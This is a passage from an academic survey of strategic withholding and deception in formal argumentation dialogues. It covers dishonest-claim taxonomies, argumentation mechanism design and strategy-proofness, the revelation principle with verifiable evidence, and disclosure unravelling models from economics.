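- Credible: the speaker believes the conclusion for the reason given.
- Misleading: the speaker believes the conclusion, but not for the reason given.
- Incredible: the conclusion holds on some, but not all, of the consistent ways of reading what the speaker knows.
- Incorrect: the speaker does not believe the conclusion, though it is consistent with the speaker's beliefs.
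- False: the conclusion contradicts the speaker's beliefs.

A player who wants to win should prefer credible claims, then incredible ones, then incorrect ones, and use false claims only as a last resort. Misleading claims don't help the player win, because the player can always make a credible claim with the same conclusion.

Even a false claim in this sense uses only rules that the player holds or has heard from the opponent. The prosecutor has the rule about the light and knows that there was a light, but the argument is dishonest because it omits the fact that the light was broken. Black and Hunter's exhaustive strategy also lets participants assert arguments that they do not accept, as agent 2 did when it relied on d, but then requires them to supply the objection. This is why such claims do not undermine soundness in an argument inquiry but do in a warrant inquiry.

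Sakama proves that if neither player's rules contain default conditions, every claim in the game is credible. Dishonest claims in these games therefore depend on reasoning in which a new fact can overturn a conclusion. Sakama also proves that an honest player who knows everything the opponent knows, and more, wins. Such a player doesn't need dishonest claims, though a player without this advantage may need them.

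### Why the transcript looks honest

Withholding breaks the exhaustive strategy but not the protocol, which always permits closing, so checking every move against the protocol will not reveal it.

In both mammogram examples, the dialogue with a hidden fact is identical to one between two agents who hide nothing. When the patient's agent hides the pregnancy, the fifteen-move dialogue is the one two exhaustive agents would produce if the patient's record did not include it. When the patient's agent hides the negative test, the seventeen-move dialogue is the same as the original mammogram dialogue, in which there was no test.

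This holds generally because each move in the exhaustive strategy depends only on the dialogue so far and the participant's own beliefs. Suppose that participant 1 hides a set of beliefs W and follows the strategy as if its beliefs were Σ₁ \ W (Σ₁ without W). Every move is then the one that an honest participant with the beliefs Σ₁ \ W would make, so an observer who sees only the transcript cannot tell the two apart.

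A less careful participant can reveal that it is withholding. Suppose the surgeon's agent opens the dialogue on the pregnancy rule at move 11, hears that the patient is pregnant, and then does not assert the argument against a mammogram. Under the exhaustive strategy, an agent opens a dialogue only on a rule it believes, so the surgeon's agent now has everything it needs to complete the argument. An observer can conclude that it has departed from the strategy, though it has not broken the protocol.

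An opponent can detect a careful participant only with some other information about what the participant knows. Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, model this with two students. Alice wants Bob to apply to Professor Charlie's laboratory and tells him that Charlie is generous. She knows that Charlie is also strict and that Bob does not want a strict professor. Bob can accuse her of hiding Charlie's strictness only if he has some idea of what she knows.

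Each student in the model therefore has an argumentation framework and a prediction of the other's. Bob may challenge Alice's argument if he predicts she has a counterargument to it that she does not reject. Alice must immediately answer with a counterargument of her own, which Takahashi and Yokohama call an excuse. They prove that a speaker whose argument was honest always has an honest excuse.

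A dishonest speaker may also have enough excuses to answer every challenge. In one scenario, Alice replies that Charlie is not strict, because she got an excellent grade for a mediocre report. Bob objects that some students failed, but she dismisses this as a rumour and says that, according to the noticeboard, everyone passed. Alice knows a counterargument to each of her own replies, but Bob does not know that she has one to the last, so he has no grounds for another challenge.

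The model assumes that Bob's prediction contains only arguments that Alice has. Without this assumption, he might accuse an honest Alice of hiding an argument she had never heard of. She might have no excuse to offer, and under the protocol a speaker without an excuse counts as dishonest, even if she was honest.

### What remains of the guarantees

| Result | When a participant withholds | Reason |
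|---|---|---|
| Soundness of argument inquiry | Survives | Every belief on the record still belongs to a participant |
| Completeness of argument inquiry | Fails | A missing fact or rule can prevent the participants from building an argument |
| Soundness of warrant inquiry | Fails | A hidden counterargument can leave a bad argument undefeated |
| Completeness of warrant inquiry | Fails | A hidden defence can leave a good argument defeated |
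| Correctness given the public record | Survives | The system computes the outcome from the record |
| Termination | Survives | The participants have finitely many beliefs and may not repeat an assertion or opening |

A verdict that is correct given the public record is also correct given the participants' pooled knowledge if the record contains everything relevant, but no one can tell from the record alone whether it does.

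If participant 1 consistently hides a set of beliefs W, the dialogue is identical to one between two exhaustive participants with beliefs Σ₁ \ W and Σ₂, so all of Black and Hunter's theorems apply to that pair. The result is sound and complete for (Σ₁ \ W) ∪ Σ₂, which is the pooled beliefs without those that participant 1 hid and participant 2 did not hold.

The full guarantee still holds if the other participant has everything in W and follows the exhaustive strategy, because (Σ₁ \ W) ∪ Σ₂ then equals Σ₁ ∪ Σ₂. For example, if the surgeon's agent also has the pregnancy on file, with the same strength, it can assert the argument against a mammogram without help from the patient's agent.

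The strength of a belief matters because Black and Hunter treat it as part of the belief. If the surgeon's agent believes only at strength 3 that the patient is pregnant, its argument is as strong as the argument for a mammogram and still defeats it. At strength 4, its argument is too weak to defeat it, and the inquiry accepts the argument for a mammogram even though both agents believe the patient is pregnant.

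## When revealing every argument is the best strategy

A participant who expects to lose by disclosing an argument has no reason to follow the exhaustive strategy. In mechanism design, a branch of game theory, designers take the participants' aims as given and look for rules under which self-interested behaviour leads to the outcome the designers want. Auction designers, for example, look for rules under which bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Rahwan and Larson applied this method to formal argumentation in 2008 and called the result argumentation mechanism design.

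### Arguments as private information

In Rahwan and Larson's model, a framework ⟨A, ⇀⟩ contains every argument anyone could put forward. Participant i privately holds a set Aᵢ ⊆ A and reveals all or part of it. Everyone reveals their arguments at the same time, and a judge computes the grounded extension of the revealed arguments. The designer wants the judge to accept the grounded extension of A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ, the set of all arguments the n participants hold. The rules are strategy-proof if revealing all of Aᵢ is a dominant strategy for every participant i.

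In Rahwan and Larson's model, participants can hide arguments but cannot invent them. They assume an outside verifier who can tell whether a participant is in a position to make an argument, and who excludes anyone caught making one up. They compare this exclusion to a court's response to perjury, which is at least to disregard all of the witness's evidence. But a witness may also withhold evidence against the defendant because it would damage the witness's own character, and they consider this almost impossible to detect.

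The model also assumes that everyone agrees on which arguments defeat which, and that at least one participant has the whole of each argument. The argument against a mammogram violates the second assumption, because one agent held the fact and the other held the rule. The theorems therefore cover participants who withhold a complete argument, but not those who withhold a premise that someone else needs.

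Whether participants benefit from hiding arguments depends on what they want. In the 2008 paper, each participant wants the judge to accept as many of its own arguments as possible. Rahwan and Larson have in mind settings such as political debates, where speakers lose face when one of their arguments fails.

### A company that gains by hiding an argument

Their main example has three participants, x, y and z, and five arguments. Rahwan and Larson leave the arguments abstract, but a dispute over a drug trial has the right structure. Let x be the drug company, y an auditor and z a critic:

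- α₁ (company): the auditor owned shares in the company, so nobody should rely on the audit.
- α₂ (auditor): the audit found that the trial was well run, so the criticism of it is unfounded.
- α₃ (critic): the trial was badly run, so nobody should rely on its results.
- α₄ (company): the trial shows that the drug works.
- α₅ (company): the trial shows that the drug is safe.

Here α₁ defeats α₂, α₂ defeats α₃, and α₃ defeats both α₄ and α₅. If everyone reveals everything, nothing defeats α₁, so the audit fails and the criticism stands. The judge accepts α₁ and α₃, so the company gets one of its three arguments accepted. If the company hides α₁, nothing defeats the audit, and the audit defeats the criticism. The judge then accepts α₂, α₄ and α₅, two of which are the company's.

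The auditor and the critic hold one argument each and cannot gain by hiding it. But the company can gain by hiding arguments, so the rules are not strategy-proof.

### Why participants with consistent arguments disclose them all

The company's problem is that α₁ indirectly defeats α₄ and α₅ through a chain of other people's arguments. One argument indirectly defeats another if a path of defeats with an odd number of steps leads from the first to the second, so a direct defeat, which has one step, also counts. The path from α₁ to α₄ has three steps: α₁ ⇀ α₂ ⇀ α₃ ⇀ α₄.

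Rahwan and Larson prove that the rules are strategy-proof if no participant holds an argument that indirectly defeats another of their own arguments. The proof relies on the lemma that adding a new argument to a framework can remove an argument α from the grounded extension only if the new argument indirectly defeats α.

The lemma follows because the grounded extension grows in rounds. If α entered in the first round, it had no defeaters, and it still has none after the addition. If α entered later, then for each of its defeaters, some argument γ from an earlier round defeats it. Since γ is two steps from α, any odd path from the new argument to γ would extend to an odd path to α. No odd path to α exists, so there is none to γ either, and the same reasoning shows that γ stays in the extension and still defends α.

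If none of a participant's arguments indirectly defeats another, revealing one more never makes the judge reject any of the participant's arguments that it would otherwise have accepted. The judge may also accept the new argument. The number of the participant's arguments that the judge accepts therefore never falls as it reveals more, so revealing everything is at least as good as revealing any smaller set, whatever the others have revealed.

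This reasoning applies to each participant separately. A critic with consistent arguments does best by revealing them all, even if the company's arguments undermine one another and the company hides some of them.

### The claimed converse

Rahwan and Larson also state the converse, that if the rules are strategy-proof, then no participant's arguments indirectly defeat one another. To prove it, they suppose that some participant's arguments do so and point out that, in the five-argument graph above, a participant gains by hiding α₁. This example shows that the theorem would be false without its condition, but proving the converse requires showing that a participant can gain by hiding arguments in every graph where one participant's arguments indirectly defeat one another.

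Hiding an argument does not always help. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, by Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, gives another five-argument graph with the same chain, α₁ ⇀ α₂ ⇀ α₃ ⇀ α₄, but in which α₅ defeats α₃. In the drug dispute, α₅ could be a second audit, by a firm with no ties to the company, which also found the trial well run. The company again holds α₁, α₄ and α₅, and α₁ still indirectly defeats α₄. But nothing defeats α₁ or α₅, and α₅ defeats the only argument against α₄. The judge therefore accepts all three of the company's arguments, whatever the others reveal, and the company can safely admit that the first auditor owned shares. The rules are strategy-proof for this graph even though it violates the condition.

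In a book chapter on the same model, Rahwan and Larson (2009), in *Argumentation and Game Theory*, make this point with a six-argument graph and no longer describe the condition as necessary. They give an exact condition instead. Write GE(X) for the grounded extension of the framework restricted to the arguments in X. The rules are strategy-proof if and only if

|Aᵢ ∩ GE(Aᵢ ∪ A₋ᵢ)| ≥ |Aᵢ ∩ GE((Aᵢ \ S) ∪ A₋ᵢ)|

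for every participant i, every set S ⊆ Aᵢ that i could hide and every set A₋ᵢ that the others could reveal. In words, hiding arguments never increases the number that the judge accepts. This is close to a restatement of what strategy-proof means, and Rahwan and Larson call it difficult to apply. A designer can look for odd paths in a graph, but to check the inequality directly they would have to go through every combination of hidden and revealed arguments.

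### Participants who care about one argument

Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé think people rarely want as many arguments accepted as possible. More often, they write, a participant wants the judge to accept one particular argument, which they call its focal argument. The participant wins if the judge accepts the focal argument and loses otherwise, so its other arguments matter only if they help get the focal one accepted.

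This change in aims can change the best strategy on the same graph. Suppose x holds only α₁ and α₄ in the chain α₁ ⇀ α₂ ⇀ α₃ ⇀ α₄. If everyone reveals everything, the judge accepts α₁ and α₃. If x hides α₁, the judge accepts α₂ and α₄. If x wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, it gains nothing by hiding α₁, because one is accepted either way. But if α₄ is x's focal argument, x loses by revealing α₁ and wins by hiding it.

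Rahwan and colleagues use the same lemma to prove that, when participants have focal arguments, the rules are strategy-proof if no participant holds an argument that indirectly defeats that participant's focal argument. This condition is weaker than the one from 2008 because it allows a participant's other arguments to defeat one another. It is still not necessary, as the graph with the second audit shows if α₄ is the company's focal argument.

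### Participants with a second choice

Whether disclosure is best depends on the participants' preferences as well as their arguments, and both theorems assume a particular kind of preference. In an example from Rahwan and Larson's chapter, Alice and Brian are deciding how to spend the day. Brian proposes a soccer match and Alice proposes the ballet, and since they have time for only one, each proposal defeats the other. Alice can also say that she is too sick to be outdoors, which defeats the soccer proposal. Brian can say that his ex-wife, whom Alice cannot stand, will be at the ballet, which defeats the ballet proposal. Neither has an answer to the other's objection.

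Neither Alice nor Brian holds an argument that indirectly defeats another of their own. Brian's objection to the ballet, for instance, is two steps away from his soccer proposal and so defends it. If each cared only about getting their own proposal accepted, full disclosure would be a dominant strategy for both. But each would rather go to the other's event than stay at home, and Rahwan and Larson set the payoffs at 2 for their favourite event, 1 for the other event and 0 for staying at home.

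If both disclose everything, their objections defeat both proposals, so Alice and Brian stay at home. If Alice is going to say she is sick, Brian does better by keeping quiet about his ex-wife, because they then go to the ballet and he gets 1 instead of 0. Alice likewise does better by hiding her sickness if Brian is going to mention his ex-wife. Without randomisation, the game has four Nash equilibria, none of which has both people raising their objections.

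If they take turns, the first speaker has the advantage. Alice can open by saying that she is sick. Brian's objection could then only keep them at home, so he holds it back and they go to the ballet. If Brian speaks first, he can mention his ex-wife and get the soccer match in the same way.

### When participants can also lie

Rahwan and colleagues also drop the verifier and let participants claim any argument in A, including arguments that they do not hold. They prove that the rules are still strategy-proof for participants with focal arguments under two conditions:

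- No argument that a participant holds indirectly defeats its focal argument.
- No argument that a participant lacks indirectly defends its focal argument, where an indirect defence is a path with an even, non-zero number of steps.

Suppose a participant hides some arguments and invents others, and the judge accepts the participant's focal argument. If the participant then adds the hidden arguments, the focal argument is still accepted, because none of them indirectly defeats it. If it also withdraws the invented arguments, the focal argument is still accepted, because none of them was defending it. The participant would therefore also have won by honestly revealing all its arguments.

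The condition on invented arguments is hard to meet. Suppose a juror's focal argument is that nobody has proved the boy guilty, and the juror has never heard that the second witness has poor eyesight. The eyesight argument would defend the juror's case, so if nobody else raises it, the juror would gain by inventing it. The condition therefore requires a participant to already hold every argument that could defend its focal argument, including any that other participants also hold. People often enter a dialogue because others have arguments they lack, so the condition will rarely hold in the dialogues where people would want the guarantee.

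### Judges who use preferred extensions

The two arguments about Nixon defeat each other, so a judge who computes the grounded extension accepts neither. In *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*, Pan, Larson and Rahwan study a bolder judge, who picks a preferred extension, which is a largest possible set of arguments that do not defeat one another and that together defend every member. A graph without cycles has exactly one preferred extension, which is also the grounded extension, so the earlier theorems still apply.

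When arguments defeat one another in a cycle, there may be several preferred extensions, and the judge has to choose one. Pan and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule can make this choice without sometimes favouring a participant or an argument by name. For example, if two participants hold one argument each and the arguments defeat each other, the situation is symmetrical, so any fixed choice favours one side. Pan and colleagues therefore let the judge choose at random, giving every preferred extension some chance of being chosen.

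Random choice gives participants a new reason to hide arguments. In an example with seven participants, one holds the arguments B and F and cares only about F. No path with an odd number of steps leads from B to F, so B does not indirectly defeat F. F is in one of three preferred extensions when everyone reveals everything, and in one of two when the participant hides B. If the judge is equally likely to choose each extension, hiding B raises the participant's chance of winning from 1/3 to 1/2. An argument can therefore harm a participant's case without indirectly defeating the argument they care about, because it can change which extensions the judge chooses from.

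Pan and colleagues can guarantee disclosure here under a much stronger condition. No path of any length may connect the participant's other arguments to its focal argument, even ignoring the direction of the defeats. The other arguments then don't affect whether the participant wins, so it has no reason to hide or reveal them.

Two other cautious rules also always give a single result. The judge can accept only the arguments that belong to every preferred extension, or only the largest self-defending set of such arguments, known as the ideal extension. Pan and colleagues show that the conditions that are sufficient for the grounded extension, for both hiding and lying, are also sufficient for these rules. They conjecture that what matters is having a unique outcome.

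### Payoffs that count disclosure itself

Fan and Toni's theorem that inquirers do best to be thorough seems to go further, because it places no condition on the graph. The difference lies in the payoffs. Rahwan and Larson's participants care about which arguments the judge accepts. Fan and Toni instead give each inquirer the payoff −|U₁| − |U₂|, where

- U₁ contains every rule, assumption or contrary that the participant holds and that is related to something in the final framework, but that nobody has put into it;
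- U₂ contains everything in the final framework that the participant does not hold.

The final framework consists of everything the two participants have said, so U₁ grows when a participant withholds relevant information and U₂ grows when a participant invents something. The payoff does not depend on the verdict. If juror 9 keeps quiet about the second witness's eyesight, he loses one point whether the jury convicts or acquits.

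The theorem usefully confirms that the thorough strategy suits people who want a thorough inquiry. It gives no reason to expect anyone else, such as a juror who wants a conviction, to follow that strategy. Fan and Toni describe their payoffs as natural and leave other payoffs to future work.

U₂ can also give honest participants negative scores, because it includes what their partner contributes. In the full dialogue between the two jurors, the final framework contains one fact that juror 8 did not hold (the second witness's poor eyesight) and three rules or facts that juror 9 did not hold. Juror 8 therefore scores −1 and juror 9 scores −3, although neither has withheld or invented anything. If juror 9 withholds the fact about the witness's eyesight, his own score falls to −4, while juror 8's rises to 0.

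If the partner's utterances are fixed in advance, this penalty is the same whatever a participant does, and thoroughness remains dominant. In a real dialogue, however, one disclosure can prompt another. Juror 9 may state the fact about eyesight only after juror 8 has stated the rule that makes it relevant. If juror 8 withholds the rule, he loses a point for hiding it but avoids losing one for hearing the fact, so he scores −1 either way. If the rule had two conditions and juror 9 knew that both were true, juror 8 would score −2 by disclosing the rule and −1 by withholding it, so a payoff meant to reward thoroughness would favour withholding. Leaving the partner's honest contributions out of U₂ would avoid this.

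### Whether a better protocol could help

Rahwan and Larson study only procedures in which everyone reveals a set of arguments once. Real debates have turns, questions and rebuttals, but in many settings adding these would not get the company to disclose α₁. This follows from the revelation principle, a basic result in mechanism design. It states that if any procedure achieves a given outcome in dominant strategies, then so does a procedure in which participants simply report their private information and do best by reporting it truthfully.

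In its standard form, the principle assumes that people can claim to be of any type, where a person's type is their private information. It can fail when what people can say depends on what is true of them. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, determined when it holds in such cases. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, works through their example of a failure. An agent has one of three types:

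| True type | Types the agent can report | Outcome the designer wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | Bad |
| 2 | 2 or 3 | Good |
| 3 | 3 | Good |

Agents of every type prefer the good outcome. The designer can succeed by giving it only to those who report type 3. Agents of type 2 then falsely report type 3, which agents of type 1 cannot do. But no procedure in which all agents report truthfully works, because it would have to give the good outcome to anyone who reports type 2, and agents of type 1 would then report type 2.

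The principle fails here because type 1 can pass for type 2 and type 2 can pass for type 3, but type 1 cannot pass for type 3. Green and Laffont's nested range condition excludes such cases by requiring that whenever one type can report a second, it can also report everything that the second type can.

Participants who can only hide arguments meet this condition. Someone who holds the set Aᵢ can report any subset T, and anything a participant holding only T could report is also a subset of Aᵢ. To see why the revelation principle then holds, take any protocol in which each participant has a dominant strategy. Replace it with a judge who asks each participant for a set of arguments and plays the dominant strategy of someone with that set for them. If a participant reports T instead of Aᵢ, the judge plays the strategy for T. The participant could already have played that strategy in the original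 protocol, since it uses only arguments in T, and would have gained nothing by it. Reporting all of Aᵢ is therefore a dominant strategy.

If the drug company knew only α₄ and α₅, the judge would have to accept both when the auditor reveals α₂ and the critic reveals α₃. A company that also knows α₁ can behave exactly like one that does not. So as long as both kinds of company are possible and the procedure decides only which arguments to accept, no protocol, whatever its order of speaking or rounds of questions, can make the judge's verdict match the pooled arguments in dominant strategies.

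### When speakers can present only part of what they have

Bull and Watson's *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design* (2002) reaches a similar conclusion about documents and other physical evidence, using Nash equilibrium instead of dominant strategies. Its condition, evidentiary normality, requires each type to have some "maximal" evidence. Anyone who can present this evidence must also be able to present everything else that type can present. The condition holds if people can show any combination of the documents they have, because showing all of them is maximal.

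A limit on how much people can present may break the condition. Suppose a speaker always wants approval and must show exactly one document. In state X the speaker has only document Q, in state Z only document R, and in state Y both. If the judge wants to approve in X and Y but not in Z, the judge must approve when shown Q, and a speaker in Y has to show Q. If the judge wants to approve in Y and Z but not in X, a speaker in Y has to show R. So neither document counts as full disclosure in Y for every purpose. If the speaker could show both, the judge would always recognise Y.

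With such a limit, the order of speaking can matter. In another of Bull and Watson's examples, a claimant and an opponent both know the state, but only the opponent has documents, and must again show exactly one. The judge should find for the claimant in X and Z and for the opponent in Y. If both sides speak at once, no procedure achieves this. In state Y, the opponent can use R to refute the claim that the state is X, or Q to refute the claim that it is Z, but must choose before knowing which false claim the claimant will make. If the claimant speaks first, the opponent can pick the right document, and the claimant does best to tell the truth.

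Bull and Watson show that simultaneous procedures are sufficient when evidence is normal. They also mention that the economists Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi suggest time limits, for instance in a debate, may restrict how many claims a party can prove. Such limits are central to the debates that Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein analyse, in which each side can present only one or two arguments. But a limit of one document does no harm if a speaker has either two documents or none, because showing one then proves as much as showing both.

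Strausz restores the revelation principle by letting the procedure specify which evidence must accompany each report. In Green and Laffont's example, an agent who truthfully claims to be type 2 must support the claim with the message for type 3, which type 1 cannot send. The designer needs a way to enforce this, such as a penalty that is bad for every type. Bull and Watson instead let the person who holds the evidence choose what to present.

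### What disclosure demands of a real participant

The condition on focal arguments requires that nothing a participant knows can hurt the case they want to win. A prosecutor who has found evidence of the defendant's innocence does not meet this condition, and neither does a company whose own study found side effects. The theorem therefore does not show that revealing every argument is the best strategy for either of them.

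Participants may also find it hard to tell whether they meet the condition, because the harmful path can run through arguments that only others hold. The company could think its arguments were consistent until the auditor and the critic supplied the two steps between α₁ and α₄. Rahwan and Larson write that a participant need only know that no imaginable argument could expose a conflict among its own arguments, but few people could know this in even a moderately complex dispute.

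Even when the condition holds, full disclosure may be only one of several equally good strategies. Suppose a juror knows about the second witness's eyesight but cares only about an unrelated argument over the jury's expenses. Disclosing this knowledge and hiding it are both dominant strategies for the juror, and the verdict depends on which one the juror happens to choose.

The theorems also take each participant's arguments as given, but real participants decide how hard to look for evidence. *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) models an agent who has to search for evidence before she can show it to the decision-maker. A company that fears what it might find can decide not to search. If it never asks whether its auditor owned shares, it does not have α₁ to withhold. The judge then accepts the claims that the drug works and is safe,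 and this counts as the correct outcome because α₁ is missing from the pooled knowledge too.

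## What a judge can infer from silence

The drug company gained by hiding α₁ because the judge computed the verdict from the revealed arguments alone, and treated any argument that nobody raised as if it did not exist. A judge who knows what the company wants could take its silence about the auditor's finances as a sign that it has something to hide. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, this kind of suspicion makes withholding useless. Economists call this unravelling.

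### How silence comes to mean the worst

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The buyer can count the apples afterwards, so the label may be vague or missing but not false. If there is no label, the buyer reasons that a seller with three apples would have written "at least three", and concludes that the box is empty. If the label reads "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers pay only for the lowest number the label allows, so the seller does best by writing the true number.

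*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, by Kevin Smith of Stanford, shows the same process in rounds. In its example, students' grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students with at least 3.8 disclose theirs. A silent student's expected grade is then 2.9, halfway between 2.0 and 3.8. Students between 2.9 and 3.8 do better by disclosing, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 2.45, so students above 2.45 disclose too. Each round halves the gap between the estimate and 2.0, until a silent student is assumed to have the lowest possible grade.

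Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result for a salesman who has data x about a product of unknown quality θ. He may report the data exactly, vaguely or not at all, but cannot misreport them. Let r(x) be his report. He could always have reported x exactly, so the report he chooses must give the buyer at least as high an estimate:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

A buyer who understands the seller's strategy is right on average, so the buyer's estimates after the reports average out to the expected quality before any report. A buyer who overestimated some products would therefore have to underestimate others, and the sellers of those others would disclose their quality. The buyer's estimates must then match the actual quality, so the report hides nothing that matters to the buyer.

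For a judge and a participant in a dialogue, the argument has four premises:

1. The judge knows what could be disclosed.
2. The judge knows that the participant has it.
3. The judge knows which verdict the participant wants.
4. Disclosure is free, and the judge can check what the participant discloses.

The judge must also draw the inference, and the participant must expect this.

If disclosure reduces a participant's payoff by c, the fourth premise fails, but only the worst-placed participants stay silent. In the model Smith presents, these are the participants whose quality x is below a threshold T, where T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the right side is T/2, so T = 2c. With c = 0.1, the bottom fifth stay silent. The reduction can be a loss of privacy, as when a patient's agent is reluctant to open her medical record. Without the third premise, the judge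 cannot tell whether a silent participant is withholding good news or bad.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one reported. A regulator who has time to read only three of a company's ten trials could reason this way, but only if they know there were ten. Milgrom notes that the main proof in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests making N random and impossible to verify, but does not explore that case.

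### Participants who may have nothing to disclose

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. He drops the assumption that investors know the manager has information. Some managers have received none and cannot prove it, so those with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed.

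Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that a participant is informed with probability p. An informed participant wants the judge's estimate to be high, and discloses if quality is above a threshold t. A silent participant is therefore one of two kinds:

- uninformed, with probability 1 − p and an average quality of 1/2;
- informed and withholding, with probability pt and an average quality of t/2.

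The judge's estimate after silence is the weighted average of the two. A participant whose quality is exactly t must be indifferent between speaking and staying silent, so the estimate equals t:

[(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt] = t.

Multiplying out gives pt²/2 + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0. The positive solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)).

| Chance that the participant is informed | Threshold t | Chance of silence | Share of silent participants who are withholding |
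|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even when 99% of participants are informed, the 9% of informed participants with the lowest quality still gain by staying silent. This hurts uninformed participants. Their average quality is 0.5, but the judge estimates it at 0.41 when half of all participants are informed and at 0.24 when 90% are. An informed participant whose quality is only 0.1 benefits from getting the same estimate by staying silent.

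Smith proves that exactly one such threshold exists and that it lies below the average quality, whatever the distribution. Smith also cites a result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that no disclosure policy could justify an estimate below the equilibrium one. A judge who infers a lower quality from silence is therefore too sceptical, even of participants who withhold information whenever it suits them.

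Later events can reveal that a silent participant was withholding information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that when investors learn bad news from another source, managers may release information showing that things are not as bad as investors feared, which reveals that they had been withholding it. In the uniform example with p = 0.5, a participant with quality 0.3 stays silent at first. If the judge then learns that quality is at most 0.5, the disclosure threshold falls from 0.41 to 0.21 and the participant discloses.

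### Why open-ended dialogues resemble Dye's case

Unravelling starts when the best-placed participant reveals something favourable. In the drug dispute, the better-placed company is the one that knows of no shareholding by the auditor, but it cannot show that it lacks α₁. The judge cannot tell it apart from a company that is hiding α₁. A judge who treats silence with suspicion therefore cannot easily get around the earlier result that no protocol can make revealing α₁ a dominant strategy for the company.

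The judge also seldom knows which arguments exist. Nobody can hold juror 9's silence about the second witness's eyesight against him without first thinking of eyesight. A judge who suspects only that something is missing has to guess how likely participants are to be informed, and a wrong guess can make the judge misjudge silence. If the judge takes p to be 0.5 when it is 0.9, the judge values silence at 0.41 and informed participants below that level withhold, but the true average quality of silent participants is 0.27.

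A specific question brings the dialogue closer to Grossman's case. Suppose that the patient's agent wants the mammogram to go ahead, that 10% of similar patients are pregnant, and that 90% of records state whether the patient is pregnant. When the surgeon's agent asks about pregnancy, the patient's agent says so if the record rules it out, and stays silent if the record confirms it or does not cover it. If h is the share of patients who are pregnant and p is the share of records that cover pregnancy, the probability of pregnancy after silence is h / (1 − p + ph), or about 53%. If only half of the records covered pregnancy, it would be about 18%.

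Black and Hunter's protocol prevents this inference. When the surgeon's agent opens a nested dialogue on the pregnancy rule, the query store contains "pregnant" but not "not pregnant". An agent whose record rules out pregnancy therefore has no permitted assertion and must close, just like an agent that is hiding a pregnancy. Silence then leaves the probability at 10%. A judge can learn from silence only if the protocol permits the answer that would clear the participant.

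### Rules that count silence against a participant

Under some rules, silence counts against the party that stays silent. When a party fails to produce evidence it should have produced, a court may draw an adverse inference, meaning it assumes the evidence was unfavourable to that party. In Takahashi and Yokohama's protocol, a speaker who has no excuse to offer counts as dishonest.

We can compare such rules in the uniform example. Suppose the judge assigns a fixed value to silence, and informed participants disclose whenever their quality is higher than that value. The table gives the judge's error, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the true quality.

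| Value assigned to silence | Error if p = 0.5 | Error if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no inference) | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| t (0.41 or 0.24) | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| 0 (assume the worst) | 0.167 | 0.033 |

Assuming the worst makes every informed participant disclose, but it gives every uninformed participant an estimate of 0 instead of 0.5. If half of the participants are uninformed, assuming the worst is less accurate than drawing no inference. If only a tenth are uninformed, it is more accurate than drawing no inference but less accurate than using t. No other fixed value beats t, because minimising the error leads to the same quadratic equation.

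Another advantage of a harsh rule is that it rewards participants for finding things out. If the judge assumed the worst but would accept a record showing that the auditor owned no shares, the company that chose not to ask its auditor would have a reason to ask. But participants cannot always find out. A worst-case rule would deny a mammogram to a patient whose record does not mention pregnancy, even though a pregnancy test would settle the question. In cases like this, it is better to investigate the missing information than to decide based on its absence.

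Penalties can also come later, after someone discovers what a participant withheld. Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, models a seller whom an investigator catches withholding with probability q. The seller then pays the buyer damages of β times the overpayment. Let P be the price after silence and v the price after disclosure. If the seller keeps the original price and pays only damages, silence is profitable when

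P − qβ(P − v) > v.

If qβ is below 1, this simplifies to P > v, the same condition as without a penalty. The damages reduce the gain from withholding but don't remove it. Buyers expect some compensation if the seller turns out to have withheld something, so they pay more after silence. Higher damages therefore lead to less disclosure in a wide range of cases. In the uniform example with p = 0.5, setting qβ to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.41 to 0.45.

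This perverse effect depends on the damages being proportional to the overpayment and going to the buyer. A fixed fine paid to someone else would discourage sellers who gain little from silence. Dye also assumes that the investigator never accuses a seller who had no information. If the investigator could make that mistake, uninformed sellers, who already receive a lower price because they are silent, could also have to pay a penalty.

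A judge can also try to learn what participants know. Dye finds in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that the threshold for withholding falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. A public register of drug trials would help a regulator in the same way by showing that a trial took place, even if the company never mentioned the result. An informed opponent could also help by supplying the missing argument.

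### Whether people are sceptical enough

These models assume that the judge draws the right inference from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game in which a sender has private information and a receiver must act on what the sender discloses. They also asked players for their beliefs, which shows whether senders who withhold information expect the receiver to draw the wrong inference.

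Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure did not unravel completely. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and those expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders left out. A juror gets no such feedback, because jurors typically decide one case and may never learn the truth about it.

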